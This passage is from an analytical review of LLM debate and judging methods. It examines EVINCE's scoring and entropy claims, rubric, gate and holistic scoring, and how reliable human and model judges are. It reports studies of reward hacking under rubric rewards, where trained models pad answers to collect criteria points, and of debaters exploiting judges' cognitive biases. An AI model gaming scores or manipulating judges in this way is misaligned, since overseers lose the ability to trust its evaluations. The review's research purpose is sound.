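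The stopping conditions favor debates that move steadily toward agreement. If a model finds a serious objection in the fourth round and shifts its probabilities in response, the distance between the two models' predictions may grow, ending the debate just when the other side should answer. This is odd for a system meant, at least early on, to expose differences. In the 2018 game, by contrast, a debater who finds the flaw late can still win by pointing to it.

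The program also keeps the result of the round that failed, so if the arguments got worse in round five, the final average uses the lists from round five, not round four.

As in SocraSynth, the description and the code differ on what happens at a plateau. *EVINCE* describes the debate as ending when the measures stop improving, but all three conditions for continuing permit ties, so two models that repeat identical lists with unchanged scores would go on forever. The rule for lowering contentiousness adds to the confusion because it also applies once new insights level off. That rule lists the measures to watch but gives no formula or threshold, so another researcher could not reproduce the steering from it.

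### How an argument score changes the answer

CRIT enters the result in two ways, with quite different effects.

The final average gives each model a weight, Ω, for the quality of its arguments:

P = (Ω_A P_A + Ω_B P_B) / (Ω_A + Ω_B)

In an example from the 2024 paper, GPT-4 gives chikungunya 50% and dengue 20%, Gemini gives them 30% and 40%, and the evaluator scores the models' arguments at 80% and 70%. The average puts chikungunya at 40.7% and dengue at 29.3%. Equal weights would have given 40% and 30%, so the quality scores hardly matter. (Chang presents these as the lists after two rounds of the dengue debate, but in the published transcript both models favored dengue.)

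Scoring each answer separately has a larger effect because it can change the answers' ranking. In the calibration example from *EVINCE*, a model gives three diseases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and CRIT rates the supporting arguments at 50%, 100% and 50%. Multiplying gives 0.25, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing these by their total, 0.65, gives about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15 (the paper prints the last as 0.16), which moves the second disease into first place.

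This adjustment is useful if the model was overconfident and CRIT detected it. Language models' stated probabilities are unreliable, and Chang wanted to avoid taking them at face value. But the adjustment makes the answer depend on small changes in a judge's marks. When the second argument scores 100%, the original favorite stays ahead only if its own argument scores above 60%. In SocraSynth's policy debate, one judge raised its mark for the same side on the same topic from 5 to 9 out of 10 when the roles were swapped. A swing that large would be enough to change the diagnosis here.

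The multiplication also treats an argument's strength as evidence about its conclusion. A correct diagnosis with a poorly written justification loses probability to a wrong diagnosis with a good justification. CRIT has no access to the patient or the laboratory, and as in SocraSynth, it scores how reasonable an argument is, not whether its conclusion is true.

### The Entropy Duality Theorem

EVINCE pairs a model that spreads its probability over many answers with one that concentrates it on a few. According to the Entropy Duality Theorem, this pairing is the best for accuracy, stability and robustness if both models have information of equal quality.

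The 2024 paper prints a proof under an earlier name, IDEA. It mixes the high-entropy list P_A and the low-entropy list P_B in proportions α and 1 − α. Because entropy is a concave function, mixing two lists never gives less than the weighted average of their entropies:

H(P_C) ≥ α H(P_A) + (1 − α) H(P_B) = H(P_B) + αΔ

where P_C is the mixture and Δ is the difference between the two entropies. The inequality is correct. From it Chang concludes that the combination is optimal, which does not follow.

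The right-hand side grows with α and is largest at α = 1, where the mixture contains only the high-entropy model. Choosing the combination that maximizes the bound would therefore mean dropping the other model. It would also favor uncertainty in the combined list, whereas the goal elsewhere in the paper is for the debate to end with low entropy.

The more basic problem is that the proof doesn't use the correct diagnosis. Entropy depends on the probabilities in a list, not on which diseases they belong to. If the patient turned out to have the disease that both models ranked last, every line of the proof would still hold, including the claim of optimal accuracy. The January 2025 version of *EVINCE* still states the theorem and refers readers to an appendix for the proof.

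A weaker claim may still hold, which is that a model that considers several possibilities can raise one that a more confident model has overlooked. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 diagnosed every case of hepatitis C as hepatitis A, while Claude, Anthropic's model, named hepatitis C in 36% of them and so could suggest the right answer to GPT-4. But Claude helps in this example because the two models make different mistakes. High entropy is a poor indicator of that, since a model can also be undecided among wrong answers. The sample is also small, with 304 cases across 40 diseases, or fewer than eight per disease on average.

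Experimenters can create entropy artificially, and one of Chang's methods does so by asking one model for a longer list of answers than the other. A list of two answers can have at most 1 bit of entropy and a list of five at most 2.3 bits, but asking for more answers does not give the model more information about the patient.

### What the experiments compared

In the main experiment, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 diagnosed the 304 distinct cases from the Kaggle collection, each listing five diseases for each case. Paired models used contrasting temperatures (the setting for how random a model's output is), and contentiousness began at 0.9.

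| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 alone | 79.5% |
| Gemini alone | 80.3% |
| GPT-4 alone | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 and Claude 3 after debate | 87.5% |
| Single models choosing only among the 40 recorded diseases | 95–97% |

The pairing of GPT-4 with Gemini also gained four to five points. A case earns full credit if the recorded disease is listed first and half credit if it is second, so a score can be higher than the share of patients whose first-listed diagnosis was right. A score of 87.5%, for example, could mean that the pair put the right disease first in three quarters of cases and second in the rest. The best pair's lead over GPT-4 equals full credit on about 14 of the 304 cases, or the gain from moving the right disease from second place to first in about 28.

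The 2024 paper gives 25% credit for third place, while *EVINCE* gives one-third credit and also gives credit for fourth and fifth place. Yet both report the same scores to one decimal place. This could happen if the right disease almost never appeared below second place, but it may also mean that the description of the scoring changed while the figures stayed the same.

More importantly, the identical figures give no reason to think that steering a debate by entropy and mutual information improves it. In the 2024 algorithm, contentiousness followed the fixed halving schedule, and the best pair already scored 87.5%.

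The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of debating, because it sets pairs of models that debated for several rounds against single models that answered before the debate. Averaging the two opening lists, with no exchange of arguments, would show how much of any improvement comes from having two models. Taking a vote over repeated GPT-4 answers would show how much comes from the additional computation. Holding contentiousness constant throughout a debate would test the effect of steering it. The 2024 paper reports none of these comparisons.

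Such controls are important because debates generate so much text. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), debates with an entropy-based decision rule raised the accuracy of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from 55.0% to 63.2% on one set of questions and from 39.0% to 45.0% on another. They also produced roughly eleven and eight times as much text as a single answer, respectively.

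*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) includes a vote as a control and tests something close to EVINCE's premise, whether entropy can identify the cases where debate will help. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 300 questions that each require linking several facts. Debate beat a three-way vote by 3.4 points overall, but its net effect was positive only where the entropy of the votes was above 1 bit, which with three votes happens only when all three differ. This partly supports using disagreement as a signal to debate.

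The signal was weak, though. Debate corrected wrong answers at about the same rate at every level of entropy. The net effect differed because debate also overturned correct answers. On the 127 questions where the vote was unanimous, debate overturned 18 correct answers and corrected 17 wrong ones. A second model, Ministral, showed the same pattern less strongly. The models were small and voted with single answers, so the study does not directly test EVINCE's lists of probabilities. It does suggest that entropy is more useful for identifying debates that can be skipped than for predicting which will succeed.

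*EVINCE*'s other experiment tested the method outside medicine by having models propose and rank judgments about bias in news articles. A falling distance between the models means less there than in diagnosis, because no laboratory result can show whether the judgment they settle on is right. Readers with different politics may disagree about the same article, and two models trained on similar text may both lean toward one side's reading of it.

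### Whether the labels were wrong

The best pair fell 12.5 points short of a perfect score. *EVINCE* (2024) compares this with a reported misdiagnosis rate of about 11% in the United States and suggests that errors in the records may explain some of the shortfall. It also claims that its method could reduce harm in 5% of diagnoses, pending verification by doctors.

The comparison doesn't show that any labels are wrong, though some may well be. According to the 2024 paper, the 11% rate covers vascular disease, infections and cancer, not all 40 diseases in the collection. The 12.5 points are not an error rate, because a correct diagnosis ranked second counts as half a case. Each distinct case also appears about sixteen times in the original 4,921 records, which would be strange if the patients had been diagnosed individually, so a hospital misdiagnosis rate is a doubtful guide to these labels.

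The best evidence against the suggestion is that, in the table of results, the models scored 95–97% when they could choose only among the 40 recorded diseases. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, the models should have had trouble matching them even with fewer options. Most of the shortfall more likely comes from the models naming diseases outside the collection, or naming them more or less specifically than the label did. Some cases could still have a true diagnosis that is missing from the list, which would force a model toward a wrong label, but finding them would require medical evidence that the collection lacks.

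Chang examines in detail one suspicious label, which records a patient as having jaundice. GPT-4 and Claude settled on hepatitis. Jaundice is a sign of liver trouble, not its cause, so the label and the models' answer may both be correct, and the paper allows that the label was a preliminary diagnosis. Marking such a record for a doctor to review is sensible. The paper also considers treating the diagnosis with the best-scored reasoning as a potential new "truth", which would let a judge of arguments overwrite the data used to test it.

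### Convergence on a mistake

The transcript of the jaundice debate also shows what the measures leave out. The models' probabilities, in percent, were:

| Diagnosis | GPT-4, opening | Claude, opening | GPT-4, second | Claude, second | GPT-4, third | Claude, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 40 | 25 | 25 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Hepatitis B | 30 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Cirrhosis | 15 | – | – | 15 | 20 | 20 |
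| Obstructive jaundice | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Acute liver failure | 5 | – | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alcoholic hepatitis | – | 15 | 15 | – | – | – |
| Hepatitis A | – | 5 | 5 | – | – | – |

In the second round, GPT-4 adopted all of Claude's probabilities, and Claude adopted all of GPT-4's, along with most of the wording of its justifications. With every pair of diagnoses treated as one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance was 0.35 both before and after this exchange, even though both models had completely abandoned their positions without explaining why. By the third round, the distance had fallen to 0.05.

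A small distance shows that two models now hold similar beliefs. They may have found the truth, copied each other or started from the same misconception. The last is a particular concern when both debaters are instances of one model, which EVINCE allows. Chang and Chang later make a similar point about a single model checking itself. They write that agreement among its samples "may be a property of the basin, not of the world," where the basin is the region of familiar answers that the samples all come from.

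In the jaundice debate, the models agreed that the patient had no fever, although the moderator's first prompt had listed "high fever" among the symptoms. GPT-4 argued in its opening that the absence of fever made a bile duct infection less likely. Claude repeated this in the second round, and both models repeated it in the third round and in their joint conclusion.

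## Holistic scores, rubric scores and gates

In the jaundice debate, GPT-4 and Claude both relied on the false claim that the patient had no fever. The more a debater's conclusion depends on an error like this, the more the error should lower the debater's score. Most ways of scoring a transcript do not adjust for this.

Suppose two debaters argue over an old road bridge. Side A wants the council to repair it, and side B wants a replacement. A judge marks both sides out of ten on the five topics they discuss:

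| Topic | A (repair) | B (replace) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 9 | 7 |
| Length of the closure | 9 | 7 |
| Historic value | 9 | 7 |
| Effect on nearby shops | 8 | 7 |
| State of the steel supports | 2 | 7 |
| **Mean** | **7.4** | **7.0** |

A argues well that a repair would be cheap and quick, and that it would keep a landmark and spare the shops. But A's plan depends on the steel supports being sound, and B quotes an inspection report that found them rusted through. B's own points are correct but rather dull.

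A has the higher average. But if the supports have failed, nobody can carry out the repair that A describes, so its low price and short closure don't matter. The average doesn't reflect this because it treats A's five points as independent.

### Six ways to turn a transcript into a result

| Method | What the judge reads | What comes out | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare winner | The whole transcript | One name | The margin, and the point that decided it |
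| Overall number | The whole transcript | One number per side | How the judge traded one quality against another |
| Summed rubric | The transcript, with a list of dimensions | A mark per dimension and a total | In the total, which mark was low and what depended on it |
| Panel vote | The whole transcript, once per judge | A count of votes | How strongly each judge felt, and the minority's objection |
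| Claim-by-claim verdicts | Each claim, with the arguments for and against it | A verdict per claim | How the claims fit together, unless someone records it |
| Gate | One condition and the evidence about it | Pass or fail | How near the side came to passing |

In the bridge debate, a judge applying the 2018 rule, under which a debater can lose for one exposed flaw, would name B the winner, while a judge going by general impression might well name A. If the council learns only who won, it can't tell which kind of judge it had.

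Overall scores, say 8 for A and 7 for B, add a margin but still give no reason for the decision. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, argue that combining many dimensions into one number makes scores harder to reproduce and requires a strong judge to be reliable. A summed rubric gives A 37 points and B 35. The individual score of 2 is still on the score sheet, but the decision uses only the totals.

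Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, use a panel to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. Models argue for each answer while a judge marks their arguments. Five jurors, each playing a character such as a retired ethics professor, then read the transcript and the judge's marks. The majority decides, and the judge's total breaks a tie. A vote can magnify a small lead. If all five jurors agreed with the marks for the bridge and weighted the topics equally, A would win 5–0 on a difference of 0.4 points.

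Judging each claim separately shows which premise is bad. Chang and Chang consider an argument that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them do better at maths. They provisionally accept the correlation, defer judgment on whether the lessons cause the better marks, and reject the conclusion about funding. In the bridge example, a judge would accept four of A's claims and reject the one about the supports. Someone must also record that the plan depends on the rejected claim, because otherwise four out of five looks like a good result.

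A gate makes that dependence part of the scoring. For example, the council could require a plan's engineering assumptions to match the inspection report. A would fail this requirement, so B would win regardless of the totals. This would show only that A's case for repair does not work, and a third option might still be better than replacement.

Gates differ in what happens after a failure. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) defines a gate as an operation that caps, masks or vetoes a score. With a cap of 4 out of 10, A would lose to B by 4 to 7. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a reward for training language models, sets the summed score to 0 if any hard constraint fails, so A's 37 would become 0. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a detected failure cancels any positive reward from the preference score,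 but passing earns nothing extra, so a model cannot collect reward just by avoiding the known failures.

### Why adding up a rubric does not solve the problem

A rubric requires the judge to record a low mark, such as a 2, on a criterion, but a high mark on another criterion can still offset it when the marks are added.

The judge in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* gives each debater up to five points on each of eight dimensions, including factual grounding, logical structure, clarity and specificity. It then averages the totals of the debaters who support the same answer, and the answer with the highest average leads. A debater with no points for factual grounding and full marks on everything else gets 35 out of 40, which is more than the 32 given to a debater with four points on every dimension.

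Giving the supports more weight in the bridge debate raises the score A needs on its other points, but A can still make up the difference. B would win if the supports counted for more than about 26% of the score instead of 20%. At 30%, A would lose with a score of 6.7. But if A then raised its average on the other four points from 8.75 to 9.5, it would score 7.25 and win again, even though the supports would still be rusted through.

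Somebody also has to choose the weights. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that when each side is better on something, a rubric does not determine a winner unless it has a rule for such trade-offs. They gave six open-weight models a list of which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The models were told to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The models got every clear case right, but they also named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where each answer was better on something, depending on the model. In 577 instances, a model made the same choice after the two answers swapped places, and each time it had chosen the answer that won more criteria, a rule the instructions forbade. Counting criteria in this way would give A the bridge debate by four topics to one.

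Those models answered without reasoning first. With reasoning on, the models tested broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But better reasoning cannot supply a trade-off rule that the rubric's author left out. When GPT-6.1-sol read full answers under a rubric with no such rule, it failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

Chang's CRIT is also a summed rubric, since it marks each reason separately and adds up the results. Multiplying validity by credibility works a little like a gate within a single reason. The claim about the supports might get 10 for validity and 1 for credibility, giving a product of only 10 out of 100, but A's other four products would stay the same. The marks in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* start at 1, so even a reason with no credibility adds something to the total.

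CRIT's search through source documents can further reduce an error's effect on the final score. Suppose every document gives five equally weighted reasons, each with a single score out of ten. If one reason's score in a source document drops from 9 to 2, that document's score falls by 1.4 points, and the score of the argument that cites it falls by 0.28.

### The argument against scoring without gates

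The case against ungated scores has four premises, and they are not equally secure.

One assumption behind gates is that some flaws are fatal. This is clearly true of the rusted supports, because the conclusion depends on them. But if A had argued only that the bridge was worth keeping for its history, and had given five separate reasons, losing one would weaken the case without defeating it. Gates therefore suit arguments with a known point of failure, and someone has to find that point.

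The argument also holds only if strengths can make up for such a flaw. In a sum with positive weights they can, because high scores on other criteria raise the total. Chang and Chang warn that without gates a high total "can hide unsupported premises." A judge giving a holistic verdict need not add anything up and may treat the rust as decisive, but whether judges do so has to be measured.

The third premise is that a flaw lowers a score only if the judge notices it. This is true of every method in the table, including gates, so it is more a reason to worry about judges than to prefer gates.

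Finally, a debater trained on the score should learn to supply whatever raises it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this outside debate by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria. The experimenters kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how the judge's verdicts were converted into a reward. Another model then scored the answers for coverage, meaning how much of a detailed checklist they satisfied, and for appropriateness, using criteria written by doctors and not used in training.

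| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One holistic score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. The resulting model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that advice to seek care should not be buried in text. Reweighting the criteria did not help (25.3), and halving the length limit barely helped (27.1).

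The likely reason is that a summed score gives credit for each criterion regardless of how hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can add as many points as the right decision about whether a patient needs urgent care, and is far easier to produce. The experimenters saw this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A debater trained on such a reward would gain more by polishing its point about the shops than by checking the supports.

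This is good evidence against sums but not against holistic scoring, which did at least as well as grouped scoring. However, the holistic judge was given the full list of criteria, which a judge of a free debate may not have. Grouping also did not prevent the damage, since the model could still trade one group off against another. A debate adds an opponent who can point out the missing decision, but under a sum the other side loses only the marks for that item.

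### Flaws that are outweighed and flaws that nobody sees

In the bridge debate, the judge saw the problem and gave A a 2 for it, but A still won because its other marks outweighed the flaw. Suppose instead that B never mentions the inspection report and the judge believes A about the supports. A then gets 9 for that topic instead of 2, for a total of 44 and a mean of 8.8. It also passes the gate, because the judge has no reason to fail it. No way of combining the marks can reveal the flaw, because the judge never saw it.

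Once the truth is known, a score sheet can help show whether the judge or the scoring rule was at fault, and the two failures need different remedies. A low mark next to the false premise means the scoring rule was at fault, while a high mark means the judge was. A winner or an overall score alone doesn't show which one failed.

Chen and colleagues changed only the scoring rule, combining the same marks for individual criteria with either a flat weighted sum or rules that could include gates. On four collections of graded answers, the rules produced the exact reference score 0.36 to 5.79 percentage points more often than the weighted sum did. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gates, because the rules also combined and converted marks in other ways. Chen and colleagues add that their method does not correct the marks themselves, so it cannot catch a flaw that the marking missed.

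Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a flaw can escape a rubric. In one, the checker passes a requirement that the answer does not meet. When they trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a better checker, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

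The rubric may also omit the flaw. Even when the model was trained with the better checker, the three strong judges' preference reversed depending on whether they used the rubric. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. Without the rubric, they also rated the trained model lower for factual correctness, relevance and concision. This is plausibly because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. A better checker cannot fix this, because it would still apply the same rubric.

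### The case for holistic scoring

A judge without a rubric can object to something that nobody thought to list. This is important in debates about policy or values, where the two sides may not agree on which claims matter. The council could write a gate for the state of the supports but would struggle to write one for whether the bridge is beautiful enough to keep. The preference that Mahmoud and colleagues found for the untrained model shows that the judges without a rubric were responding to something the rubric had missed, though it doesn't prove they were right.

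Scoring the parts of an argument separately can also miss how they fit together. If three witnesses each saw a lorry hit the bridge in poor light and had no chance to compare stories, their accounts may be persuasive together even if none is convincing alone. A judge who passes or fails each account separately could reject all three.

Marking criteria separately has a similar drawback. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main tests to avoid halo effects, in which one strong or weak quality affects the marks for everything else. Such an effect is usually a bias, but in the bridge debate the rusted supports *should* lower A's mark for cost, because they make the cheap repair impossible. A judge who sees only the arguments about cost cannot make that connection.

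Strict gates also reject sound arguments. If a judge correctly passes a true premise 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, an argument with five true premises passes 77% of the time, and one with twenty passes only 36% of the time. Requiring every claim to be true would also fail a good argument for getting the year of the bridge's construction wrong. In training, a single gate over everything leaves little to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all its groups into one, about two thirds of the batches of answers to the same question received identical rewards, so training could not favor one answer over another. Giving partial credit within groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, and the paper does not claim that hard gates are better.

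Holistic scoring appears to work less well for grading finished answers. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a single direct score matched the reference less often than a weighted sum did on all four collections, by about 1 to 9 points. This need not conflict with the medical experiment, because a weighted sum can be a reasonable measure of answers that weren't written to exploit it and still be a bad target for training a model.

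A single holistic verdict also takes little computation, while checking claims separately takes more with each claim. Harrasse and colleagues report that a single judge comparing two answers used about 850 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) and agreed with people 72.5% of the time. A one-round debate with a jury used 3,050 tokens and reached 85.1% agreement, and a longer one used 4,650 and reached 86.3%. Most of the one-round format's gain came from having several jurors, since five jurors without assigned characters reached 81.3%. Each of those jurors still gave a holistic judgment, so a supervisor with more computation available can collect more holistic verdicts instead of using a stricter rubric.

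## How reliable holistic judges of debates are

The jury that Harrasse and colleagues built usually agreed with people, but people can be wrong too. Judges can also be tested for consistency, which means that a judge keeps its verdict after a change that shouldn't matter, or that several judges reach the same verdict on one debate. In the bridge debate, five judges could all choose repair, choose it again after the sides swapped places, and match a poll of the townspeople, yet still be wrong because the supports had rusted through. Many studies of judges measure only consistency or agreement with people, not correctness.

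### The same story, argued differently

Detective stories have a known culprit, so judges' verdicts can be checked. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, analysed the verdicts of 369 people on debates about four short mysteries. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had suspected most. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent any. Each participant judged one debate without having read the story. The debate had six turns, in which each side described the events, made its accusation and rebutted the other side's case. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

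Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known bias. They did this equally often for the side that was right and the side that was wrong.

| Bias | What the rewritten side did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added a second reason, with its own facts | 11.1 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early point as the standard for everything else | 9.2 |
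| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 |
| Fallacy | Relied on a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 |

Across all four, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The samples were too small to establish an effect for any one bias. The verbosity result is hard to call a bias, because the longer version contained more evidence from the story, which a sensible judge might well give more weight.

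Rewriting seems to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. People chose the first speaker in 71% of the unaltered debates, in 67% of those where the first speaker's text had been rewritten, and in 50% of those where the second speaker's had. The average gain of 8.6 points is half the gap between 67% and 50%. Only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so some of the difference between the speakers may be chance.

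The experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. But training would select arguments in much the same way.

A bigger limitation is that the opponent's text stayed the same, so if one side's new rebuttal contained a false dilemma, the other side never pointed it out. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on that reply, so the experiment is better evidence of how people judge than of how well debate protects them. It also doesn't show that debaters would learn these tactics in training, because Liu and colleagues told the models which ones to use.

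### Accuracy and speaking order

Participants named the culprit about 51% of the time in both the altered and the unaltered debates, where guessing between the two suspects would give 50%. The rewriting changed verdicts without making them less accurate on average, because it helped the culprit's accuser as often as the opponent. In training, a debater could still learn to use the tactics for whichever side it was defending.

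Speaking order appeared to have an even larger effect. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. However, that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference that Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking first could also come from the stories themselves. The stories varied widely in difficulty. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. Running every debate in both orders would separate the two explanations.

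Researchers can easily test whether model judges are consistent. Harrasse and colleagues had model judges compare two chatbot answers, then compare them again with the order swapped. A single juror gave the same verdict both times in 81.7% of cases, five jurors in 90.1%, and five jurors with assigned characters in 94.8%. The larger juries were more consistent, but this doesn't show that their verdicts were correct, since a juror that always preferred the longer answer would score 100% on the same test.

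### Whether noticing the tactic helps

After giving a verdict, participants in the detective study said which side had seemed more biased. The 30% who identified the rewritten side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This is the closest the study comes to showing that noticing bias protects judges, but some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants were also poor at telling whether a debate had been altered, since 55% reported bias in the altered debates and 49% reported it in the unaltered ones.

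Spotting the rewritten side did not make people more accurate either (52% of those who spotted it were right, compared with 51% of those who didn't). That side was telling the truth half the time, so distrusting it lost about as many correct verdicts as it gained. A judge needs to know whether the conclusion still holds without the bad argument, which is harder to determine than whether an argument is manipulative.

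Neither experience nor confidence made people more likely to be right. Fewer than half of those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right. Of those who knew detective stories well, 42% were right, compared with 58% of those who did not.

People who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave a reason. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the clue was marks in the bedroom carpet that matched the thief's high heels. Of those who relied on physical evidence, 85% named the thief, compared with 25% of the others, several of whom suspected a colonel because his suit had large pockets. But in a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. In the altered debates, those who cited physical evidence also chose the rewritten side 69% of the time.

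Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that direct a judge to the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, but they did not test any such remedy.

### How far model judges agree with each other

Model judges can disagree widely even when nobody has rewritten a debate to mislead them. In *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote 7,000 arguments for 300 debates on policy motions. Six other models then ranked all the arguments in each debate, usually 20 or 40, from strongest to weakest.

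Two judges put a pair of arguments in the same order about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. The average Kendall's tau between two judges' rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.34 when models had written the arguments independently and 0.31 when the models had debated in turns. In a debate about police searches, five judges ranked the same argument for requiring warrants 5th, 7th, 17th, 19th and 20th out of 20.

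Better instructions did not solve the problem. Misra and colleagues gave the judges a precise definition of a strong argument as one whose counterarguments had been answered. Agreement rose slightly for the independent arguments, to 0.39, but fell to 0.06 for the turn-based debates. Two other rewritten prompts also lowered it.

GRASP replaces the overall ranking with many small judgments. For every ordered pair of arguments, a model scores how strongly the first attacks the second, from 0 to 1. A formula then turns these scores into a strength s for each argument:

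s_j = (1 + β Σ D_kj s_k) / (1 + α Σ W_ij s_i)

Here W_ij is how strongly argument i attacks argument j, and D_kj is how strongly argument k defends j by attacking its attackers. Misra and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.6. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the program repeats the calculation until the strengths settle.

Suppose someone argues that repairing a bridge would be cheap, and the claim that its supports have rusted attacks this argument with a strength of 0.8. The repair argument's score falls to 1 / 1.8, or 0.56. Someone then objects that the inspection report is out of date. This attacks the rust claim with a strength of 0.5, lowering its score to 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. The objection also defends the repair argument with a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so the repair argument's score rises to (1 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (1 + 0.8 × 0.67), or about 0.81. The score would rise by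 the same amount if the objection were false.

With GRASP, tau between judges rose to about 0.62, meaning they ordered roughly four pairs in five the same way. Five of the six models ranked the argument for warrants first, and the sixth ranked it second. One likely reason for the higher agreement is that mistakes in hundreds of small scores partly cancel out. The comparison is somewhat unfair to holistic judges, because ranking 40 arguments at once is much harder than naming the better of two sides. These results therefore do not show how often judges would disagree about a winner. GRASP also requires a lot of computation, with 380 scores for 20 arguments and 1,560 for 40.

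Misra and colleagues also checked whether GRASP's scores matched what people find convincing, using 5,717 online debates whose readers had voted on which side was more convincing. The side with the higher GRASP score won the vote 49.3% of the time, and the correlation between the difference in scores and the margin of the vote was −0.009. An older and smaller model supplied the attack scores, so the test does not directly assess the six judges, and Misra and colleagues did not test the holistic rankings this way. GRASP's scores are consistent, but they showed no sign of agreeing with people's judgments. It is also unknown whether the scores are correct, since policy motions have no recorded answers and a false argument that nobody attacks keeps its full strength.

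Judges can also agree because they copy each other. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models from different providers judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, which standard tests could check. Voting independently, the models were unanimous on 25% of the pieces. After each saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning once, almost no disagreement remained. Most of the change came from seeing the verdicts and from having a second look, while a full exchange with reasons added only 4.3 points.

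This kind of agreement makes a panel harder to correct. Replacing one judge's vote with a vote based on running the code changed some of the panel's decisions before the discussion, but none after one round of it. Carro and colleagues can separate the influence of a debate from that of a group because each judge gives a second individual answer before the judges vote or deliberate.

### Matching human scores

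How well model judges agree with people depends partly on whether one compares their rankings or their actual marks. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models mark 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already marked each speech on the same scale for Project Debater, IBM's debating system. The larger models ranked the speeches in much the same order as people did. Some agreed with individual raters as closely as the raters agreed with each other, and one, Qwen-72B, agreed slightly more closely.

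But the stronger models gave lower marks, especially to machine-written text. Qwen-72B gave speeches by expert human debaters about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the human marks. This difference hardly matters for finding the best speech, but it would change the results if a speech had to score at least 3 to pass. On average, the GPT-2 speeches would pass with human judges and fail with Qwen-72B. The difference would also matter in EVINCE, where the size of a mark determines an answer's weight.

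Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. The five best judges, including models from other companies, all rated these above the speeches by human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether the judges recognised better writing or favoured a style that people would not. The judges' earlier agreement with people was measured on older texts, the most advanced of which dated from the time of GPT-2, so it is weak evidence of how they would judge current debaters, especially those trained to please them.

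The task also leaves out much of what a debate judge must do. The speeches had no opponent, so a judge never had to notice that one side had ignored a serious objection. The human raters marked whether each text was a good opening speech for its side, and a speech can be good in that sense while defending something false.

Harrasse and colleagues report the most favourable results for elaborate judging. With GPT-4-Turbo as the evaluator, their jury beat a single judge by 12.6 points in agreement with people and by more than 13 points on two other sets of questions. With Llama-3-70B, its lead over a single judge shrank to 5.6 points, and its lead over ChatEval, an earlier system in which several models discuss an answer, was only 0.8 points.

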